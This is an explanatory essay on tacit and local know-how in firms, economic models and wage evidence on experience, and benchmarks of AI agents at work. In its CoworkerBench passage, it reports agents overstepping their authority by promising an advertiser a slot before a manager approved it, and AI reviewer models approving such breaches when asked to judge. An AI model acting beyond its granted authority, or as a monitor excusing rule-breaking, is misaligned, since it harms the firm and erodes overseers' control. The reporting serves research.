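# Tacit knowledge, AI adoption in firms, and the loss of experienced staff

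## What is tacit knowledge, and where does a firm keep it?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, named the idea in the 1950s, and economists and management researchers later used it to explain why some firms have advantages that rivals find hard to copy. It has practical importance again now that firms give office work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as mail, files and code. An agent can read a firm's records, but much of what experienced staff know is not recorded. How much that matters depends on what kind of knowledge is missing.

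An accounts clerk has paid a manufacturer's suppliers for fifteen years. She follows a written procedure for matching each invoice to the purchase order and delivery note before approving it. That procedure is codified knowledge, meaning knowledge set down in documents, rules, code or data that others can use without its author. She also knows that one haulage company always overcharges by billing for pallets it has already taken back. This is unwritten knowledge. Nobody has recorded it, although doing so would take one sentence.

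Her ability to spot a false invoice is tacit knowledge in the strict sense. Some invoices look wrong to her before she has found anything wrong with them. She can name a few of the signs, but she cannot list them all or say how she weighs them. She also knows who knows what and who can get things done. When the haulier's bill needs correcting, she rings a woman at the depot who can issue a credit note the same day, rather than the number printed on the bill.

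The clerk could write down the pallet problem this afternoon, but she could not write down how she judges things by eye. Business writing tends to hide this practical difference by calling everything outside the written procedure "tacit". Where the difference does not matter, "local know-how" can refer to all the tacit and unwritten knowledge specific to one organisation.

### What people know and cannot tell

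The best-known statement about tacit knowledge is in Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". His reasoning is easier to follow in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which begins with the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to make the small muscular movements that keep the bicycle upright, since she makes them, but she cannot say what they are. She can ride without falling off even if her theory of how she balances is entirely false.

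Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A skilled person attends to the whole performance, which he called focal knowing, while relying on the parts that make it up, which he called subsidiary knowing. She cannot focus on a part and rely on it at the same time. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat during the stroke misses the ball. Skilled people therefore have trouble reporting how they do what they do, because they don't attend to the parts while using them.

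Recognition works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students still have to learn from a teacher at the bedside what those symptoms look like in a patient. People can recognise a face at once, but the description they give of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentioned that the British police assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then used the picture as only one clue among several.

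Polanyi considered two objections. The first was that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. He answered that people had the skill before anyone studied it, and that a list of movements is always incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of putting them together. The second was that teachers do teach skills. He answered that a lesson works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the instruction and the act. These answers imply only that people can have a skill without a list of its parts, and that such a list is not enough to give them the skill. They do not commit him to the view that the parts will stay hidden forever. His claim is more modest than the one economists later named "Polanyi's paradox" and treated as a limit on automation.

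He also made the much broader claim that all knowledge rests on tacit knowing, because no statement means anything until somebody understands it. If he was right, even the clerk's written procedure is incomplete on its own, because whoever follows it has to be able to recognise a delivery note.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, he explained that he took so long to see the division because all tacit knowledge feels the same to a person who lacks it, since the only way to get it is to spend time with someone who has it.

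Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or does not realise what a colleague needs to be told. Collins had seen this in the early 1970s among scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they had to pick up from one another in person was of this kind.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals have it only by taking part in that society's life. Collins gave the example of a master baker, arguing that machinery can take over much of the baker's work but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He made the same point about martial arts, where everyone involved would know that winning a bout by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat was not a proper move.

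Collins held that relational knowledge can become explicit a piece at a time, and that science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge. He thought collective knowledge could not become explicit "as far as we can foresee". He did not claim that this would always be so, and thought some genius might explain the social world tomorrow. He also insisted that real jobs mix all three kinds of knowledge.

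The clerk's job combines different kinds of tacit knowledge, though little of it is bodily skill like riding a bicycle. Her knowledge of the pallet charges is relational. Knowing how hard she can press a small supplier in a bad month without insulting them seems collective. Her eye for false invoices is harder to classify. If she developed it from thousands of past invoices, studying them might reveal the signs she uses. But if it depends on what people in the trade currently consider normal, no archive will contain all of it. For office work, then, most of the argument is about where relational knowledge ends and collective knowledge begins.

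### Knowledge that no single person has

Firms hold knowledge in the way people work together, as well as in individual people's heads. The standard account of this comes from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Their central concept is the routine, a firm's regular way of getting something done, which they treated as the organisational counterpart of an individual's skill. Firms "remember by doing", according to AcaWiki's summary of the book.

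Closing the books at the end of the month is a routine. Warehouse staff send their stock count, the clerk chases missing invoices, and the controller estimates what has not yet arrived. There may be nobody at the firm who could describe the whole process accurately, but it works because each person knows one part of it and what to expect from the people who do the steps before and after.

Foss (2009), in *Bounded Rationality or Skilled Performance?*, reads Nelson and Winter as writing far more about tacit knowledge than about the limits of managers' reasoning, which many economists had taken to be their main subject. On his reading, they meant the routine to express how tacit and firm-specific productive knowledge is. Becker, Lazaric and colleagues (2005), in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, report that Nelson and Winter, writing with two colleagues,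 later described routines as "repositories of organizational capabilities". The word "repositories" can mislead, because the knowledge in a routine ultimately resides in individuals, as AcaWiki notes.

A group also needs a way to find out who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a shared system in which each person remembers some things in detail and keeps a rough directory of what the others remember. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes how people fill in the directory. They begin with stereotypes about strangers. Later they agree who is responsible for what, notice who is better at what, and keep track of who heard a piece of news first or dealt with it last.

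Their experiment used 59 dating couples. Each person studied 64 sentences, in seven subject areas such as food, history and television, either with their own partner or with a stranger from another couple. The pairs expected a joint test but could not talk while they studied. When no one assigned them subjects, real couples recalled 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers recalled 27.6. The experimenters told other pairs which partner would be the "expert" in each subject. Among these pairs, strangers recalled 30.1 items and real couples only 23.8, because the assigned roles interfered with the unspoken division of labour the couples already had.

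The couples' advantage without a scheme was small, and Wegner and colleagues called it not particularly robust. The harm done by the imposed scheme was clearer. Students memorising facts are in a very different situation from staff in a firm, and the results don't measure how large the effect would be there. The mechanism does carry over, though. People who have worked together for years have a directory of who knows what that nobody designed, and a tidy reallocation of responsibilities can damage it without anyone noticing that it was there.

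Across a whole workforce, such directories form an informal network, the ties through which staff get advice and help. In a 1993 *Harvard Business Review* article, David Krackhardt and Jeffrey Hanson urged managers to map these ties by asking staff whom they go to for help, because the resulting advice network often differs from the organisation chart. For example, three departments ring the clerk when a supplier stops delivering, though the chart shows only that she reports to the controller.

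### The photocopier technicians

Photocopier repair provides a closely observed case of tacit knowledge in a firm. In the 1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, trained on the company's machines and then followed its service technicians around. According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), Xerox held that technicians needed only to read and to use hand tools, since the service documentation would direct everything else. The company also discouraged them from spending time talking to each other.

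Orr found that the technicians managed to do the job by talking to one another. Individual machines had their own quirks, and new faults kept appearing that the manuals didn't cover. Over breakfast and lunch the technicians swapped what he called war stories, terse accounts of baffling faults and how somebody had worked out the cause.

Brand explains one of these stories in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Xerox had improved a circuit board in one of its copiers. The old board burned out whenever a dicorotron, one of the parts that control the electric fields used for copying, shorted. The new board withstood the short, but the machine crashed and displayed the code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual's page for E053 listed components to replace but did not mention dicorotrons, so technicians spent hours replacing good parts. The storyteller and a colleague had spent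 four hours looking for the fault. They kept running the machine until it failed, and eventually a second code, F066, appeared alongside E053. The manual's page for F066 led them directly to the dicorotrons.

Every fact in that story could be written on an index card. In Collins's terms it is relational knowledge, and it was missing from the manual because the engineers who wrote the manual had no way of hearing about it. Technicians also used stories to work through a diagnosis. In a passage quoted in *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007), Orr described them telling stories when they knew a great many things about a machine but the facts did not add up. Going over similar cases was a way of "pushing the facts around". Listeners also knew who was talking and how good he was, so they could judge how far to believe him.

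Xerox's researchers first spent several years on an expert system, an AI program built from rules for diagnosing faults, and showed it to technicians in 1991. The technicians admired it but said it would be of little use, because it covered only common faults that they all knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and checked themselves, each with a problem, a cause and a solution. Brand reports that in a French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka had about 10 per cent lower parts costs and service times after two months than 40 similar technicians without it. In Canada, maintenance costs fell by 5 to 8 per cent.

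Those savings are real, but the figures come from a small trial and from the company itself. Cox does not dispute that Eureka worked, but he objects that later accounts treated the database as if it held what Orr had found. It left out the improvisation between colleagues, the history of a particular machine in a particular office, and the work of handling customers, who caused about half the faults. Orr had anticipated this, remarking that audiences who heard about the stories responded almost automatically that somebody should collect them in a database.

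### Writing it down

Much of the hope that firms can turn what their people know into documents comes from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. In his model, knowledge passes through four conversions. An apprentice absorbs tacit knowledge by working beside an expert (socialisation) and later puts it into words (externalisation). The firm combines those words with other documents and designs (combination), and staff practise the result until it becomes second nature (internalisation). The cycle then repeats with more people involved.

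His best-known example is a bread machine. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita, now Panasonic, could not get their prototype to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She called this the "twisting stretch", and after a year of trials the team built a machine that reproduced it using ribs inside the dough case.

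Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* sets out the main criticism of Nonaka's model. Polanyi saw the tacit and the explicit as inseparable sides of every act of knowing. Nonaka's model treats them as two separate categories, which makes conversion look like a single easy step and turns "tacit" into a label for anything not yet written down. Nonaka later moved to a continuum between the two, but Kimble considers this still fundamentally different from Polanyi's view. The bread machine example at least partly supports the criticism. The engineers found one crucial movement and a different mechanism that produced it, but they did not extract the baker's knowledge, and people still had to judge whether the bread was good.

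Economists, by contrast, asked why so much knowledge that people could write down stays unwritten. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) took a sceptical view of the subject. They divided knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what they cannot articulate. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrated on the second. They argued that whether a firm codifies this second kind depends on the costs and benefits its people perceive.

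Cowan and colleagues also warned that researchers can mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge, and thought that many studies had done so. A research group may know its own handbook so well that nobody opens it any more. An observer who sees no document in use may then wrongly conclude that the knowledge is tacit.

It is easy to underestimate the work of writing knowledge down. People need a shared vocabulary before they can write anything useful, and they may disagree about what the right practice is. Somebody then has to keep the document up to date, which is easy for a stable physical process but hard when the knowledge is about shifting relations between people. The clerk could write one line about pallets in two minutes, and it may stay true for years. A guide to handling each of three hundred suppliers would take weeks, and parts of it would be out of date within months. Writing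 knowledge down also makes it easier for competitors to copy.

Kimble doubts that the calculation can be done so neatly. A firm that records the knowledge it can see may neglect and eventually lose the rest, as Xerox nearly did when it relied on its official account of the technicians' work. The warning is fair, but the economists are still right that much of what passes for tacit knowledge is unwritten because nobody has had a good enough reason to write it down.

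Steinmueller points out in *Economics of knowledge codification* that innovation can change the technologies used to codify knowledge, so the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge moves. AI agents may move it again, because they can read and write far more documents than a person would attempt.

An agent starts a task with what its model learned in training, mostly from material produced outside the firm. Everything else has to come from its context, the information that people give it or that it can look up while it works, such as the request, attached files, past correspondence and the supplier database. Firms can add to the context with skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task that an agent loads when it needs them. A skill file for the clerk's job might set out the order of the checks, the haulier's pallet charges and the name of the woman at the depot.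 Somebody first has to get those last two items from the clerk by interviewing her, watching her or going through her past decisions, a process specialists call elicitation. Without them, an agent would pay the bill unless it inferred the pallet problem from old invoices and credit notes.

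## Why would missing know-how hold back a capable AI agent?

A more capable AI model could still overpay the haulier, because better reasoning does not by itself supply a fact missing from the model's context.

The general argument is that AI models learn from what people have recorded, but firms have never recorded much of the knowledge they rely on. Most work needs both kinds of knowledge, so a shortage of the unrecorded kind limits how much good work a firm gets done, however well AI models use the recorded kind.

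### From missing facts to missing output

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a paper on software engineering at Yahoo, contrasts public code with a company's own. Public projects come with explanations for outsiders, and AI models have trained on a great deal of similar code. A company's deployment procedures, compliance rules and team conventions are private, so a model will not learn them from more public data.

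Long before AI agents existed, the economist Friedrich Hayek described "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" and how much people still have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training, in a passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, find such knowledge in a present-day firm's chat threads, voice notes, and the margins of its sales documents, and in the gap between what the customer database shows and what actually happened. Much of this is recorded, but in places where nobody looks. An agent with permission to search the firm's messages could find some of it, but knowledge that nobody ever typed or recorded is harder to get.

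The haulier's bill shows that work needs both kinds of knowledge, which is the third step. Bakal adds that the harm can be much larger than one mistake. An agent breaks a convention it has no information about, an engineer corrects it, and the agent then breaks another. Each round adds failed attempts and corrections to the agent's context, which makes its later work worse. The corrections come mostly from senior engineers, who have the least time to spare.

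The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because missing know-how limits output only if nothing else can make up for it. An agent that worked out the pallet charges from old invoices and credit notes would be making up for it through brute effort. The main dispute is whether such effort can replace local know-how in general.

### Impossible to capture, or only expensive?

The argument that missing know-how holds back AI agents has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, some know-how can never be captured, so agents will always fall short of experienced staff. In the weak form, firms can capture the know-how, but only slowly and at a cost, so agents do worse wherever nobody has done that work. A firm has to keep its experienced people if the strong form is right, but it could pay to replace some of what they contribute if only the weak form is.

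Economists long had a good reason to believe the strong form. A conventional computer program carries out steps that a programmer has specified, and people cannot specify the steps for much of what they do. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) describes this obstacle, known as Polanyi's paradox, as a major constraint on computers before AI. The paradox explained why computers replaced so many clerks and typists but few managers, doctors or lawyers.

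Autor did much to establish the paradox as a limit on computers, but he does not think it limits AI in the same way. He calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" because it learns from examples and doesn't need anyone to write the rules. The economist Talamas makes the same point in slides, where a table assigns codifiable office work to ordinary business software and non-codifiable office work to AI. Autor does not conclude that experts become superfluous, and compares AI to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a home hobbyist.

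Programmers needed people to spell out the rules they followed, whereas machine learning needs records of what people did. An AI system might learn to spot false invoices from the fifteen years of invoices the clerk has approved and rejected, even if she can't explain how she does it. But it won't find the name of the woman at the depot in any file if the two of them only ever speak by phone, although the clerk could give the name in three seconds.

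*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) has the same implication. It argues that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down, not just too bulky, so better recording tools would never capture all of it. But it also argues that the most valuable abilities of language models are unexplainable in the same way. If so, an AI model may still be able to have knowledge that no one can write down.

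Some writers still think AI cannot supply tacit knowledge. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis writes that experienced workers' tacit knowledge "cannot be replicated by AI". He uses this to explain his wage figures and does not argue for it separately. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics comes close to the same view in Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*. He thinks AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get but has little effect on local knowledge. His example is the head of engineering at a factory, who chooses staff and machines, plans the layout, and then has to persuade everyone else to accept it.

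Garicano's better reason, given in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, is that the people around a manager will not share some of what they know because doing so would give away their bargaining power. An agent could lack such knowledge even if it could be stated in a sentence. He also says that decisions need somebody whom others can sue, sack or blame. He grants that AI could in principle acquire that standing if legal institutions developed to support it, so his claim is about firms as they are now.

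Bakal holds the weak form, and blames poor results on how firms organise their knowledge, which he thinks they can fix. Yahoo wrote 87 skill files for its agents, and 67 engineers who answered an anonymous survey reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That is encouraging, but these are users' own estimates, and they do not measure how much of what senior engineers know ended up in the files. However, Bakal also cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which simple instruction files lowered agents' success rates and raised their running costs by more than 20 per cent.

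Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, go further than Bakal and expect powerful AI to codify local knowledge that was previously tacit and inseparable from the person who had it. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, adds that a firm's headquarters could then use the knowledge without leaving the decision to the person on the spot. This theory is about transformative AI, but it has some early support. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that know-how an AI model drew from experts' conversations was more useful than the experts' own account of it.

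Polanyi's paradox no longer gives much support to the strong form as a general claim about AI. The remaining argument covers only know-how that left no trace and know-how that its owners prefer not to share.

### Why a task is not a job

Even an agent that does a task well may not be able to take over the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In its economic model, a job consists of two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other, depending on how much it costs to separate the tasks. If separating them costs little (a weak bundle), AI takes one task and the job shrinks. If it costs a lot (a strong bundle), the person keeps the whole job and does it better with AI's help.

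Travel agents did both kinds of work. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest, and employment in the trade is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com-boom peak. The agents who remain plan complicated trips and charge for advice. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, according to Silicon Continent.

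Local know-how helps keep the tasks in a job together in two ways. First, firms often cannot tell in advance which cases will need it. Wu spent time with a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. The company still needed people to recognise what customers were not saying outright, and a senior manager said constant switching between AI and staff would cost too much. Second, doing one task can teach a person something she needs for another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient.

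Garicano treats reconciling ledgers as a weak bundle and notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks will fall 6 per cent over a decade, while the number of accountants will grow 5 per cent. But the clerk learned about the pallets by matching invoices. If an agent does the matching, she keeps the phone calls to suppliers and gradually loses the knowledge that made her good at them. A firm could easily miss this loss when it separates the two tasks.

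Bundles of tasks can also weaken over time. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano said that the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordinating AI with people becomes easy, AI will do more of the tasks and leave workers with little of the original job.

### Two kinds of knowledge in one equation

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, put the fourth step of the argument into an equation. A worker's output F depends on codified knowledge, Z, and practice-based knowledge, T:

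F = [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The weight α sets how much codified knowledge matters relative to practice. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, so that each is of limited use without the other.

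Z is the sum of what the worker learned at school and what AI supplies, so AI can substitute directly for schooling. T comes only from experience, and AI does not add to it.

If the two inputs have equal weight and σ is 0.5, the equation simplifies to F = 2ZT/(Z + T). With Z and T both at 1, output is 1. If AI raises Z to 4, output rises only to 1.6, and even an unlimited supply of codified knowledge could not lift it above 2. If experienced people then leave and T falls by half, output drops from 1.6 to 0.89. That is a loss of 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent (from 1 to 0.67) without AI, so the firm depends more on its experienced people than it did before.

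The result reverses if the inputs are substitutes. With σ at 2, halving T reduces output by 27 per cent before AI and by 19 per cent after.

| Elasticity σ | Output after AI raises Z from 1 to 4 | Loss from halving T, before AI | Loss from halving T, with AI | Output with AI and no T at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6 | 33% | 44% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.25 | 27% | 19% | 1 |

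The last column shows that if σ is 2, a firm that lost all its practice-based knowledge could still produce as much with AI as it used to produce without AI. If σ is 0.5, it would produce nothing. The percentages don't show that, even with substitutes, the firm loses more output in absolute terms than it did before AI (0.42 units against 0.27), because it has more output to lose.

These figures are all illustrative. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that σ is below 1 rather than estimating it. They also assume that AI supplies only codified knowledge, but note that AI supplies the tacit input in other recent theories, including one by Ide and Talamàs. If an agent learned enough from old invoices to replace the half of T that the firm had lost, output in the example would return to 1.6.

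The equation predicts that AI will change how much experience and schooling add to pay. In the example with complements, a 1 per cent increase in a worker's practice-based knowledge raises output by 0.5 per cent before AI and 0.8 per cent after, so experience should earn more. With substitutes, the figure falls to 0.33 per cent, so experience should earn less. Schooling should earn less in either case, because AI now supplies most of what schooling used to provide.

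Levy Yeyati and colleagues then add a term for obsolescence. Some of what people learn on the job is specific to the old way of working and loses value when AI changes how the work is done. Older workers have more of this knowledge. They also gain less new judgment from each additional year, since people learn fastest at the start. An extra year of experience could therefore become more valuable early in a career and less valuable later.

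### What American wages show

To test this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used 655,919 observations of hourly wages from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do, using an index built before ChatGPT. They then compared the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

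The difference-in-differences design measures how the extra pay associated with another year of schooling or experience changed in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then subtracts the change in unexposed occupations. A general rise or fall in programmers' pay would not produce a result, because the design compares pay among people in the same occupation.

Before the release, an extra year of schooling in exposed occupations was associated with 7.5 log points higher pay (a log point is roughly 1 per cent). Afterwards, this return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the comparison group, or about 7 per cent of its earlier value. The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers, did not change measurably at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 log points at twenty-five. The estimated change turns from positive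 to negative at 18.1 years.

That last figure means that each year of experience beyond 18 now adds less to earnings than it used to, not that workers with more than 18 years lost out to their juniors. Before the release, workers with 25 years of experience earned 26.8 log points more than those with five, and the estimates imply that this gap grew by about one point.

The fall in the return to schooling doesn't help test the argument about know-how, though the study gives it considerable weight, because the equation predicts that fall whatever the value of σ. The size of the fall also depends on how researchers treat very high earners, whose pay the survey caps. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the Census Bureau's substitute values for capped earnings, the fall shrank from 0.55 to 0.09. They consider that check too harsh because it gives every capped worker in a month the same wage.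 A cap applied uniformly to all years gave a fall of 0.53. A working paper by Absawy (2026) that uses the same survey reports a rising education premium.

The main evidence for complementarity is the rise in the return to experience early in careers. The rise held up in most checks, including one that let each occupation have its own returns before the release. There was no effect when the release date was falsely set to the start of the pandemic. But the rise was much weaker with a different index of AI exposure. Selective hiring could also explain it. Firms in exposed fields have been hiring fewer young people, and if those they still hire are unusually able, early-career pay would rise faster even if the value of practice hadn't changed.

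The evidence is weaker for late careers. Complementarity alone predicts a higher return at every age, so explaining the fall requires the obsolescence term, and the data cannot separate the two forces. Returns at 25 years of experience may already have been drifting before ChatGPT. More flexible curves put the fall later, with little effect at 25 years and a clear one by 30 to 35. The figure of 18 years therefore depends heavily on the curve shape the researchers chose.

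Experience is also a rough proxy for know-how. Levy Yeyati and colleagues calculate it as age minus years of schooling minus six, so it counts all the time since leaving school, including any years out of work. A clerk who spent fifteen years with one manufacturer looks the same as one who spent three years at each of five. Only the first has fifteen years of one firm's local know-how, which is what the argument is about. They cite a 2006 study by Huckman and Pisano showing that cardiac surgeons' performance was partly specific to the hospital where they operated, but their own data cannot show whether AI has changed the value of such knowledge.

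Davis used US wage data to calculate the experience premium, the percentage gap between experienced and entry-level pay, for 205 occupations. In occupations with no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. In those with the highest premiums, the same increase was associated with growth about 0.2 points higher, and at the median premium of 40 per cent he found no clear effect. This fits the idea that AI raises the value of experience. But Davis used the same exposure index as Levy Yeyati and colleagues, and occupations with high premiums, such as law and insurance underwriting, differ in many other ways from those with low premiums, such as fast-food cooking.

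The wage evidence somewhat favours complements early in a career, but it shows little about any particular firm. Tests of agents themselves, such as the benchmark CoworkerBench, provide more direct evidence on that.

### Is the missing know-how worth having?

Missing local know-how may not hold AI back for long, because much so-called tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, as economists have pointed out. This is largely why the weak form is more credible than the strong one. But somebody has to notice what is missing before anyone can write it down, and an agent that overpays the haulier leaves behind a bill that looks correctly paid. Bakal cites 1990s research by Gabriel Szulanski, who found that good practices spread slowly even inside one company. Often people could not tell which parts of a practice made it work, and unwillingness was not the main cause. AI may well make it easier to find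 what is missing, in which case missing know-how would delay capable agents rather than stop them, though nobody yet knows for how long.

Some of this know-how may also not be worth preserving, because it consists of workarounds for bad systems. The copier technicians' story about E053 was valuable because the manual was poor, and the clerk's knowledge of the pallets is valuable because the haulier's billing is poor. If somebody fixed the billing, that knowledge would be worthless. The obsolescence term in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' equation allows for such losses, and the late-career fall in returns is consistent with them, though the study did not observe any workarounds. A firm that counts every trick its veterans know will therefore overestimate what it stands to lose. But until somebody fixes the system, the firm still needs the workaround, and the people who use it are the ones who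 know what needs fixing.

The most serious objection is that agents may not need to copy what staff do, because firms can redesign the work around AI. The clerk's employer could require hauliers to report returned pallets electronically and have software reject any bill that does not match the reports. Nobody would then need her knowledge of the pallets or her contact at the depot.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a series of steps and let firms group neighbouring steps into chains that AI runs from end to end. A firm can benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if passing the work to her and back would lose more than her skill adds. Firms could then stop using local know-how even where it is still superior. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change the boundaries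 between jobs without automating anything, by reducing the context lost when work changes hands. He also finds that standardised interfaces can cause sudden reorganisation, whereas smooth improvements in technology cause only gradual change.

New firms can go furthest, since they have no old routines to replace. Garicano describes Base44, an app-building service that Maor Shlomo started with about $15,000 and no employees, using AI to write 90 per cent of the code for its user interface. Within six months it had more than 250,000 users, and the website company Wix bought it for $80 million. But a software start-up is a favourable case, because Shlomo could design the whole operation himself and had no factory or long-standing suppliers to manage.

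Before an established firm can safely redesign its work, it has to find out how that work actually gets done, which the official procedure does not show. Garicano says putting AI into an organisation may be "the ultimate messy job", because it means changing workflows that people have reasons to defend. Whoever specifies the electronic pallet reports has to know that pallets are a problem, and at this firm only the clerk knows that. Redesign can greatly reduce how much local know-how a firm eventually needs, but the firm needs more of it than usual while the redesign is under way, so it is a mistake to let experienced staff go beforehand.

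## How much worse do AI agents do without local know-how?

An agent may overpay the haulier because nobody ever recorded the pallet charges. It may also have failed to search for an old e-mail that mentions them, or found the e-mail and paid the bill anyway. The accounts look the same in all three cases, but the agent lacked know-how only in the first. In the other two, it made poor use of information the firm already had.

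Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score AI models, don't test how models cope without local know-how, because they give the model everything it needs. They measure what *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls technical difficulty, meaning how hard a task is for somebody who already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people. For example, working out an employee's length of service after a merger takes easy arithmetic, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and people who have left.

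Barres and colleagues used an AI model to go through the papers describing 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 118 were described as including organisational difficulty of any kind. Tacit knowledge appeared in two, and knowledge held by colleagues in four. Coverage is improving, since a third of the benchmarks published in 2026 included some organisational difficulty, compared with one of the 49 published before 2023. But a high score on a typical benchmark still shows little about how well an agent would do the clerk's job.

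### A working day among simulated colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the difficulty is mainly organisational. An agent works for one day in a simulated organisation. It starts with the material that any new employee would get, such as the firm's handbook, and receives work by mail, chat and calendar. The benchmark has 100 of these days, covering 60 occupations. An AI model plays the 482 colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The model also grades each day against a list of things the agent should or should not have done, and the agent succeeds only if it passes every check.

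On one of these days, the agent works as a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell the newsroom and deal with an advertiser who had bought time during the show. The best agent did all the routine work in each of its three attempts, but in two of them it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved one. In one of those two attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

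This was typical. Barres and colleagues tested 11 models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, for 20 configurations in all. On average, the agents passed 92.8 per cent of the technical checks and 69.7 per cent of the organisational ones. They did worst on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, passing 61.3 per cent. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, succeeded on 84.0 per cent of the days at least once in three attempts, but on only 50.0 per cent all three times.

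Every check cites a place in the simulated world where the agent could have learned what was expected. For example, the rule about replacement slots was in the advertiser's contract, among the agent's files. The failures therefore show poor use of available organisational information, and the 23-point gap between technical and organisational checks doesn't measure the effect of missing know-how. The size of the gap also reflects the design, because the researchers deliberately kept the technical side easy. They included only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so an ordinary working day would probably produce fewer failures.

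Higher reasoning effort reduced agents' failures to act when they should have by 30 per cent, but reduced their failures to hold back by only 10 per cent. The models also did not reliably recognise the mistakes afterwards. When Barres and colleagues asked five of them whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the checks, four objected to fewer than half of the days that had failed. In 39 per cent of the lapses they let through, the model described the act that broke the rule and approved of it. One wrote that the television slot was the director's to schedule. A firm that uses one AI model to supervise another could easily miss such errors.

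The researchers also put 54 professionals in the same jobs, some with an AI assistant and some without. On the 27 tasks that allowed a comparison, the average agent outscored the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 points on organisational checks other than discretion. Agents and professionals did about equally well on discretion and fairness. The professionals were at a disadvantage because the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time and they had to read everything at human speed.

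They were also new to the company, like the agents, so the comparison includes no one with the clerk's fifteen years of local know-how. An experienced employee might know at once which promises she is allowed to make, but a fictional company has no experienced employees to test.

### Knowing where to look and whom to ask

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) came closer to testing missing know-how by using the records of a real drug company, which they disguised and rebuilt. They gave three agents eight tasks based on events at the company. In half the runs, an agent could see every file open to an employee in the relevant post, which for some posts meant 775 files. In the other half, it could see only the files that one of two industry experts had picked as relevant, typically about nine. The agents met 68.0 per cent of the grading criteria with all the files and 76.7 per cent with the experts'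 selection.

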